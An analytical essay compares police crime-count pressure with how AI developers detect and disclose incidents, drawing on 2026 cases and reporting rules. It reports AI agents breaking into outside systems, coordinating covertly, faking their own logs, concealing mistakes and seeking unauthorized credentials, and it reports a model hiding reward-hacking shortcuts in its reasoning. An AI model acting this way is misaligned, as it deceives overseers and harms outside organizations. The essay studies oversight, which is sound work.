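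GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that there is little research on whether safety incentive schemes affect injury reporting. GAO identified six studies of incentive schemes and other safety policies, and several experts told GAO that certain schemes were linked to reporting. GAO concluded that rewarding low injury rates may discourage reports and that open communication may encourage them, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*.

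A scheme that prevents injuries and a scheme that hides them can look the same in a company's records. To tell them apart, researchers need another source, such as the workers. Tahira Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, used a survey of 1,238 employees in 33 organizations to study accidents that employees do not report. Supervisors' enforcement of safety practices predicted under-reporting more consistently than the organization's overall attitude to safety did. This suggests that teams in the same company can differ a good deal in what they report, though the study did not test what happens when supervisors answer for a count.

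Most of the schemes that GAO reviewed also differ from CompStat because they reward workers rather than their managers. Managers may be more willing than workers to hide injuries, because a worker who stays silent to win a prize gives up medical help or time off, while the manager doesn't suffer from the injury. But managers also need the injured person to keep quiet. David Michaels, then head of the federal workplace safety agency, objected to both kinds of reward. Downs and Conn quote him as strongly disapproving of "bonuses for managers that drive down injury rates".

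### Which conditions recur?

| | Network Rail | TVA nuclear sites | Dallas–Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | Indirect for local managers; contractors could lose work | Company bonuses of over $2.5 million | No link found |
| **Fear** | Widespread among managers, workers and contractors | Workers became more reluctant to report | Not established as a cause |
| **Targets or rankings** | Accident-rate targets and a league table | Bonuses tied to injury rates | National goal of fewer errors; facility award |
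| **Who shaped the record** | Line managers and contractors | The contractor's safety manager | The facility's managers |
| **How it came out** | The regulator questioned the ratio of injuries | Investigation by TVA's inspector general | Whistleblowers |

Under-reporting does not require a pay incentive, since there was no sign that pay mattered at Dallas–Fort Worth. Fear is well documented only at Network Rail. In all three cases, a low count benefited the people judged by it or their organization, and someone on the same side could influence what was recorded without an effective outside check.

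These conditions don't make under-reporting inevitable. At the other air traffic facilities, the quality assurance manager also reported to the people being judged, and the FAA wanted fewer errors at every facility. Yet those facilities wrongly blamed pilots about one-eighth as often, so local managers evidently made a large difference.

RSSB similarly blamed the combination of numerical targets and Network Rail's culture rather than the targets themselves. This is plausible, but the two are hard to separate because RSSB's reviewers also found that the targets and league tables had helped create the culture of fear.

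For most injuries to Network Rail's own employees, a safety reporting team separate from the managers being judged already made the final decision on whether the injury was reportable. But the team relied on what line managers put on the form. If a manager wrote that someone had lost only two days of work, the team had no way of knowing that the person had spent the rest of the week on light duties.

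## How closely do AI developers' incident reviews resemble CompStat?

OpenAI's published incident procedures do not describe rewarding or punishing managers for the number of incidents their teams record. OpenAI or other developers may still do so, since companies rarely publish how they appraise managers. In published procedures, the closest resemblance to CompStat is that a developer's own staff decide what counts as an incident.

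### Does any developer judge managers by incident counts?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. It covers how OpenAI detects incidents, grades them, investigates them and decides whether to tell a regulator. It does not set incident targets, rank teams or link anyone's pay to incidents.

In May 2024 Microsoft, which also builds AI models, announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress against its security plans and milestones. Executives reach a milestone by finishing work, such as replacing an old login system, so hiding a break-in wouldn't help them reach one. The scheme is closer to the behavior-based rewards that GAO described than to a bonus for low injury rates, although executives could still exaggerate their progress.

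Shares give executives a less direct reason to care about incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). An incident that drove away customers could reduce the value of that stock by more than any plausible bonus. But investors can react only to incidents they hear about, so holding stock gives executives a reason to resist disclosure rather than to stop staff from recording incidents.

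### How a report travels through OpenAI

OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow an internal plan to decide whether it counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. A response team looks for the cause, contains the damage and works on a lasting fix. Staff also check whether the law requires the company to report the incident. OpenAI does not say who rates the severity or whom they answer to, details that mattered a great deal at Dallas–Fort Worth.

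In September 2026 OpenAI added a process for reviewing misalignment, which is when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as concealing a mistake. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The reviewers decide how much investigation the case needs before OpenAI publishes it. If they decide against publishing, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership.

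Employees who are worried about safety or a colleague's conduct can also use the Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January. It covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. OpenAI asks them to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of work first, but they can go to the Compliance team or use the anonymous hotline it runs at any time.

OpenAI's compliance team consults relevant experts and can pass a safety concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders who recommend safeguards for powerful models. The company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and the board committee oversees the decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

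AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, welcomed Compliance's central role. It had worried that the legal team was too involved and might have conflicts of interest. It also noted that OpenAI had not made clear whether the experts would come from inside or outside the company.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, interviews those involved and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation.

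Suppose an engineer believes a manager graded a serious incident as minor. If the engineer alleges that the manager deliberately broke company policy, the complaint is about misconduct and goes to an investigator. If the engineer only thinks the grade is too low, the complaint is a safety concern, and Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people have already decided the matter. Few engineers could prove that a manager downgraded an incident on purpose, so many such complaints would probably go through the weaker process for safety concerns.

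OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. The ban covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as isolating someone. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, the company may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after the case closes. OpenAI also requires managers to pass concerns on promptly.

However, the policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Network Rail workers described managers giving people bad shifts as punishment for reporting accidents. A manager at an AI developer might instead write a lukewarm performance review, and the employee would have to show that the review was not honest.

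### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic's published reporting policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. Employees and board members can report anonymously, and outside research partners apparently can too. Anthropic posted an updated version in March 2026.

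Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of making the policy work, or to the company's president if they concern the officer's own behavior. This exception helps if an employee accuses the officer directly. But many reports that the company had broken its safety rules would reflect badly on the officer responsible for those rules, even if they named somebody else.

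Most developers promise less than Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. For governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

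Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check other teams' work. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a good audit team could still score zero if its policy didn't mention the team. They also predate OpenAI's revised reporting policy. Still, few of these companies had publicly committed to the kind of internal check that the NYPD has run since 1999.

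### A comparison with New York

| | CompStat in New York | OpenAI's published procedures |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency of review** | Figures every week; each commander questioned about once a month | After an incident, with a further review "if needed" |
| **Number counted** | Seven index crimes in each precinct | No published totals by team or manager |
| **Sanction** | Ranking, public questioning, possible loss of command | None linked to counts, but incidents can delay work |
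| **Who classifies** | Officers and supervisors in the precinct | OpenAI staff; safety and alignment teams review suspected misalignment |
| **Who outside can check** | Victims know what they reported, but the auditors work for the NYPD | Regulators see what the company must report; outside assessors have some access |

The cases of Network Rail and TVA suggest that the frequency of review may be the least important of these differences. The lack of an incident count matters more. Managers at OpenAI who report one more incident do not move down any published ranking, and an executive reading about a single incident is likely to ask what happened rather than why the total rose.

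Incidents can still set back the people working on a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. Its guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents.

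A manager with a deadline therefore has a reason to hope that nobody records anything that would stop the work. In the formula for a manager's choice, the delay is part of c, the penalty for a recorded incident, even if nobody counts incidents. CompStat-style counting gives managers a reason to hide even trivial incidents, because each one adds to the total, whereas the risk of a pause would give them a reason to hide only incidents serious enough to cause one, which are also the hardest to hide.

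It is harder to say whether the people who classify incidents at OpenAI are independent. The safety and alignment teams that review misalignment cases are not necessarily the ones whose project produced them, so they may resemble Washington's old Staff Review Unit. But alignment teams also work on making models behave as intended, so when a model misbehaves, they may be judging a failure of their own work. That could lead them to prefer a charitable interpretation even if nobody punishes them for a high count.

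In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would conduct embedded assessments of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic also plans to host embedded evaluators, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its share-offering documents (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

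Assessors who test a monitoring system can discover what it fails to detect. To find downgrading, they would also need to compare a sample of raw logs with the incident records, as the British inspectors did with calls to the police.

### Will automatic logs make incidents harder to hide?

An AI agent's actions can leave a detailed electronic log before any manager hears of an incident, whereas a robbery often leaves little evidence beyond the victim's account and the officer's report. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, such as those for running programs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

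Several engineers may be able to read the same log, and a manager who wants to hide an incident needs all of them to stay silent. Suppose each has a 5% chance of exposing the manager, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n engineers does so is

$$d = 1 - 0.95^n$$

The chance of discovery is 5% with one engineer, 14% with three, and 40% with ten. In the earlier example, a manager who cared only about penalties would report an incident if that chance was above 10%, so three engineers would be enough.

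Real colleagues are not independent in this way. They may share a deadline, own stock in the same company, or all assume someone else has already reported the problem. If they all defer to one senior engineer, ten of them may provide little more protection than one.

Somebody also has to read the logs. Washington's police software recorded edits, but nobody routinely reviewed them. People who do read a log can still interpret it to suit themselves, as managers did with the radar data at Dallas–Fort Worth. An AI developer's log may show exactly which files an agent opened, but someone still has to judge whether its actions were "significant".

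A log also can't help if the monitoring misses something. Anthropic let an outsider, METR researcher David Rein, look for gaps in its detection. He spent three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

Automatic monitoring also gives managers a new way to lower the count. A monitor might flag 200 sessions a week, 10 of which contain real incidents. If a manager makes it less sensitive, it might flag only 40, including 6 of the 10 real incidents. The team then saves hours of checking false alarms, and its incident count falls by 40%. Engineers often make alarms less sensitive for good reasons, so it would be difficult to show that anyone had done it to improve the figures.

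### What could make under-reporting worse than in the police?

AI developers probably record far fewer incidents than a police force records crimes, so hiding one lowers the total by a larger percentage. Hiding one is also less likely to look suspicious, because a team that averages four unrelated incidents a year will have two or fewer in about a quarter of years by chance alone. But with so few incidents, executives have time to examine each one properly, which the NYPD's chiefs could not have done with 430,000 major crimes.

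Definitions are unsettled, so an incident can also be left out of one total because it was counted in another. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. If an agent uses a stolen password to log in to a second computer, staff could reasonably file the event under either plan. A count of AI safety incidents alone would leave out any that staff had recorded as cybersecurity incidents. Filing under either plan is not wrong, as long as somebody adds up both lists.

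A crime victim can complain to a newspaper if a police officer refuses to write a report. Some AI incidents have no victim, but when an agent reaches another organization's systems, that organization can discover it. The public learned of recent incidents through independent research, government evaluators, AI companies' own announcements and companies that rogue agents had broken into, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the think tank GovAI. GovAI also wants rules that would make it easier to trace actions to the agent responsible. Without them, a victim may know that an AI system broke in without knowing whose it was.

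Secrecy makes it riskier for employees to expose problems. OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company. It lists unauthorized disclosure to the media as misconduct, although European law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. An OpenAI employee who took internal records to reporters, as Adrian Schoolcraft did with his evidence about the 81st Precinct, could lose their job.

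AI developers have legitimate reasons for this rule, since an incident report might explain how to get around a safeguard. But it means that employees can take evidence outside the company mainly to regulators, who may not be interested in a minor incident. According to Anthropic's summary, California's whistleblower protections cover reports of breaches of the state's AI law and of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported that a manager was leaving out near misses might not qualify, although near misses are among the events most likely to go unreported under pressure. OpenAI's ban on retaliation is broader and covers any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm.

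### What developers have to report to governments

| Rules | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary |

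California's threshold for mandatory reporting is high. For example, under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI.

SB 53 also requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are the closest the law comes to a regular review, but they cover risks rather than incident counts. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more about internal use, including how staff report incidents, and note that there is no standard procedure for doing so.

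New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

In the EU, developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in. However, GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an outside investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another.

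The US federal channel, which NIST, the NSA and CISA set up in October 2026, accepts reports of near misses as well as incidents. Developers that follow the accompanying guidance keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause of each incident and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The White House has been stricter. In the same month, its task force on advanced AI said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer writes, and asked a defense official to design a process for doing so.

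### How a whole company can end up in a commander's position

These laws punish developers for failing to report, which should encourage honesty. But a company may also suffer for what it reports. A candid report can show what failed, what engineers knew and when. Those details can help people prevent the next incident, but, as Hoefer observes, they can also help someone sue or prosecute the company. Customers may leave, and a regulator may demand changes.

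A company's leaders then face much the same choice as a precinct commander. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost the company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that staying silent carries a 20% chance of exposure. Leaders who cared only about money would report the incident only if exposure would cost more than $100 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is one hundredth of that, so most of the deterrent would have to come from the scandal, further lawsuits and the loss of the government's trust. EU fines deter more because they can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

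Companies may also disclose incidents voluntarily to warn other developers, shape future rules or avoid the greater embarrassment of someone else breaking the news. OpenAI published six cases of misalignment in September 2026 and described the step as voluntary. Fried and Sabin's headline still led with the number of incidents. If journalists or regulators started ranking developers by how many incidents they disclosed, the company that looked hardest for problems could come last.

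The pressure on a company can reach its managers even if nobody judges them by a count. Executives who dread a public report may ask hostile questions when an engineer brings them bad news, and managers will notice. Leaders can also avoid learning about incidents by spending less on monitoring, because California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident.

A precinct commander can lose his post, but an AI company's founders may be harder to remove. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its founders would control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and that an independent trust would choose a majority of the directors. Directors can ask for incident reports, but if they rely on executives to compile them, they have the same problem as a police chief who relies on precinct commanders for crime figures.

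## Do incidents at AI developers go unreported, and is pressure on managers the reason?

Several incidents at AI developers went unreported for weeks or months in 2026. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed most of them. At OpenAI, staff noticed early signs of one serious incident, but the people in charge did not understand what the signs meant. The company's leaders reportedly knew about another incident for weeks before outsiders exposed it.

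There is no public evidence that a manager hid an incident to keep a count down. Such evidence would be hard to find, because most known incidents came to light after an AI agent reached somebody else's computers or website. If a manager left a near miss out of the company's records, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

| Incident | Developer | How it came to light | Where most of the time was lost |
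|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's monitoring | Escalation |
| Posts on a German wiki | OpenAI | Outside researchers | Disclosure |
| Six cases of misalignment | OpenAI | OpenAI's announcement | Detection or disclosure |
| Three break-ins during testing | Anthropic | A search of old test transcripts | Detection |
| Contractors' misuse of models | Anthropic | An outside tip | Detection |
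| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Anthropic noticed it about two months later | Detection |
| 20 visa applications | Anthropic | Anthropic's announcement | Unclear |

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough dates to work out how long each stage of the incident took.

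In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

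The security team opened a formal incident on July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage. The team rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. Staff had noticed the message board at least twice by then, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know it existed.

The agents broke into Hugging Face within the next week or so. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and its investigators made the connection the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they found out when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that the credentials had already been revoked. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, two days after the alert but eight weeks after its team saw the first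 signs.

Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) complain in an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. That is true, but OpenAI says it did not know about its own role until July 20. The worse failure was that OpenAI's leaders did not understand in May or June what their staff were seeing. If they had, they might have stopped the tests before the agents reached anyone else's servers.

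The security team opened an incident on July 5, so this does not look like a manager hiding one. But the team treated the problem as a security fault in one service and missed that agents were working together without permission. A manager who deliberately downgraded the incident could have left a similar record. OpenAI says that nobody yet understood the wider implications, and that it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. The June 27 decision is harder to explain by ignorance, because the responders had already traced the alert to the agents.

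The independent investigation did not settle this question. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to understand what the agents did, not to judge OpenAI's managers. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

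The investigators had limited access, though. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress who had asked OpenAI to release its logs (Casar 2026), complained in a letter to the company that they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That period began a month after the internal team first noticed the message board and ended six days before OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents.

The investigators found that some agents had faked records of their own actions or tried to alter the transcripts, which matters for anyone relying on automatic logs. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board alerted a human.

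California officials put the break-in below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in, because OpenAI had built that model only for internal research. OpenAI's staff therefore had little reason to think that the early signs in May might create a legal duty to report them.

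### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement led other developers to check their own records. They quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

More is known about Anthropic's search, partly because Casar also sent it a letter complaining about its answers. Anthropic began reviewing test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

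Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Someone who read 100 transcripts every working day would take nearly two years, on average, to find one, so it is not surprising that nobody found them by chance. But Anthropic disclosed the incidents before the end of July, no more than eight days after it started looking. It probably could have found the April incident much sooner.

The purpose of the tests may also have made real incidents harder to recognize. PBS reported that Anthropic defended itself by saying developers test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do. People who expect a model to attack computers in a test may not realize when one of the computers is real.

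These cases count as detection failures only if nobody had noticed them before July 23. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an outside company involved in the tests, had seen unusual activity earlier. He wrote that Anthropic's reply did not address this. If an engineer had seen something odd in April and kept quiet, that incident would count as an escalation failure instead.

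Anthropic also failed to notice some misuse by people. In April 2026 it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had gained access to its models and were using them for work they had not been assigned. Their route in had been open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

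With the false tip to the Philadelphia police, too, most of the delay came before Anthropic detected it in late September. The company told the police only one or two weeks later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

The 20 visa applications date from May and August. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself reported them to the government, and disclosed them publicly in October along with several other unintended actions. The May applications were not among the three incidents Anthropic had announced in July. The July search may not have covered those tests, or may have missed the applications. Anthropic may also have known about them for some time before it told anyone. Casar had asked which period and which types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and the answer would help show which explanation is right.

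### What OpenAI knew and did not publish

The clearest failure of disclosure involved DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents there. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents were responsible and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

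The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. If so, the incident had already been detected and escalated, and no manager further down could have been to blame for the silence.

OpenAI had little legal reason to publish the incident. According to Fortune (2026), no US law required it to disclose what happened. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report, but would not say when. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either.

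Besides the wiki incident, Koch lists later news reports about OpenAI's agents on an Australian Medicare website and on US government websites. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

On September 16, OpenAI published the disclosure rules it had promised after the wiki report, along with six more cases. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorized to use, and uploaded files to public websites. Most of these cases could easily have stayed secret because they left few traces that outsiders were likely to recognize.

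Fried and Sabin report that the earliest of the six cases happened in October 2025, when a model uploaded material to a public file-hosting service. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the cases as behavior the company had observed in the last six months. If both are right, OpenAI noticed the October upload in mid-March at the earliest, and may then have taken up to six months to publish it. Or "six months" may be a loose description.

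Under the new rules, OpenAI says it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving other organizations, go on a slower track with no fixed deadline. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

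These deadlines could shorten delays like the one over the wiki, although OpenAI might have put that case on the slower track because it involved someone else's website. They would have done less to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, but the team that saw the message board in May would first have had to recognize it as a possible incident. OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing when it is unsure whether an incident is significant, which would help with borderline cases if somebody flags them.

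### Has OpenAI punished staff for speaking up?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

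OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny it and say they believe all their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs. According to Koch, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported this within minutes. Balesni said he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

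Koch and two coauthors treat the dismissals as evidence that AI companies cannot police themselves. They work with AI whistleblowers, so they have a clear point of view. Companies need to protect some information, and an investigation can require an employee to keep secrets even from people trying to make AI safer. OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its accusation, so we can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

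They could discourage reporting either way. Other employees know little more than the public about what happened, and have to guess how the company would treat them. Wang's account might worry them most, because she says she promptly reported her own mistake and still lost her job. Employees who believe her may keep quiet about theirs. Staff who deal with outside evaluators may also become more guarded, just as OpenAI begins to let more of them in.

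David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was well placed to know which incidents reached the report writers, but his complaint about culture was general, so we can't infer from it whether managers were holding incidents back.

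None of these disputes is about a manager's incident count. At most, they suggest some employees have reason to fear speaking up. Fear also helped to suppress accident reports at Network Rail, but reviewers there could link that fear to accident targets and a league table. The dispute at OpenAI is about who may share information with outsiders, which mainly affects disclosure.

### Which explanation fits best?

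Weak monitoring explains the most cases. It accounts for the incidents that Anthropic found in old transcripts, the false police tip and the contractors' misuse. OpenAI gives the same explanation. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked adequate controls for catching such incidents and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

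Companies have a reason to prefer this explanation, since missing an incident is less embarrassing than hiding one. But outsiders' discoveries also support it, and at least two companies had the same problem. Managers at both may have been under similar pressure, though it is simpler to suppose that AI agents are hard to monitor and that both companies had invested too little in monitoring them.

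Pressure on managers can still cause weak monitoring, because managers help decide how closely to look. Casar asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied them. If the reports are accurate, the reason matters, because an engineer might have disconnected the systems to fix a technical problem, to speed up the tests or to avoid seeing the results.

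Release deadlines could help explain why OpenAI kept its tests running after the alerts of June 27 and July 5. After the break-in, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model and paused some other work. Staff who guessed that an alarm might lead to such a delay had a reason to hope that the problem was minor. But there is no public evidence that they were thinking about the schedule. They may have judged that rebuilding one service was enough.

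Legal exposure explains silence at the top of a company better than it explains missed warnings in May, because much of the legal pressure came later. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things. Such demands could make engineers more careful about what they write down. New York's new law may have a similar effect. Matias and Zhang argue that it gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting incidents.

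So far, though, disclosures have increased along with the legal pressure. OpenAI published its six cases about three weeks after the Alabama subpoena, and Anthropic published more incidents in October. This makes sense if companies now think they are more likely to be caught. In the earlier example, a company with a 20% chance of exposure gained by disclosing only if exposure would cost it more than $100 million. If outside researchers raise that chance to 50%, disclosing pays off once exposure would cost more than $40 million.

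Fear of bad publicity fits the wiki incident well, since OpenAI reported it to the EU at some point but did not tell the public until researchers had. A company preparing to sell shares might also want to keep incidents quiet, but it has to tell investors about serious risks and could be sued if an incident emerged after the sale. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip a few weeks before it filed documents for its share offering in late October, which is consistent with wanting to get bad news out early.

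Each of these cases can be explained without pressure on managers to keep incident counts low. Nobody involved has said publicly that managers feared a higher total. The best-documented failure to escalate an incident was at OpenAI, and that incident was so serious that a manager would have worried far more about its consequences than about adding one to a count.

The Hugging Face break-in is only weak evidence against the idea that AI developers in general put pressure on managers to keep incident counts low. If such pressure exists, it should suppress minor incidents and near misses first, and those rarely become public. Similarly, looking only at murders would be a poor way to judge whether the NYPD downgraded thefts.

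### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Different causes should leave different traces inside a company.

| Main cause | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | Incidents in logs that no employee had looked at |
| Release deadlines | Fewer reports just before a launch, and more afterwards |
| Legal exposure | Fewer or vaguer written reports in every team after a subpoena |
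| Publicity or a share offering | Steady internal reporting, but fewer public disclosures |
| Count-based pressure | Incidents that staff had seen but not recorded, mostly in teams whose managers answer for totals |

Suppose a company judges half its managers by incident counts, and investigators check a large random sample of logs from each half. They find 20 real incidents in each sample. Staff had noticed eight of the 20 in both halves, so monitoring was equally good. If staff had recorded seven of those eight under managers who were not judged by counts, but only three under managers who were, pressure from the counts would be a likely explanation. Investigators would still need to check whether the teams under managers judged by counts also had tighter deadlines.

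If staff in the second group had instead noticed only three incidents and recorded all of them, their reporting would have been honest, and the problem would be that they noticed too little. Investigators would then want to know whether and when the group's managers had cut back on monitoring.

Interviews would help show whether staff failed to report incidents out of misunderstanding or fear. It would be especially useful to know whom OpenAI's internal team told about the message board in May, and what happened next. If the team never mentioned it because it seemed unimportant, better training might have been enough. If a manager told the team to drop it, investigators could ask what that manager stood to lose. METR has said that a thorough investigation would require staff interviews and complete transcripts, according to The Decoder.

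An anonymous survey could show whether such experiences were common. Like the survey of retired New York officers, it could cover both unrecorded incidents and pressure, whether from deadlines, lawyers or managers' targets. Surveying people who had left would reduce the fear of retaliation, though those with a grievance might be more likely to respond.

In his letters, Casar asked both companies how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted limits, and whether the company had told anyone about each case. By his account, neither company answered. OpenAI presented its six cases as examples, so they do not provide that count. A full count would show how many incidents the company knew about but did not disclose, although it could not include incidents that nobody had noticed or passed on. Casar also asked Anthropic for its rules on when staff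 must tell leaders about an incident, which would show how much is left to a manager's discretion.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a penalty that produced a misleading improvement. The model writes out its reasoning as it works on a problem, and during one training run Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Google reported that the number of shortcuts the model wrote about openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

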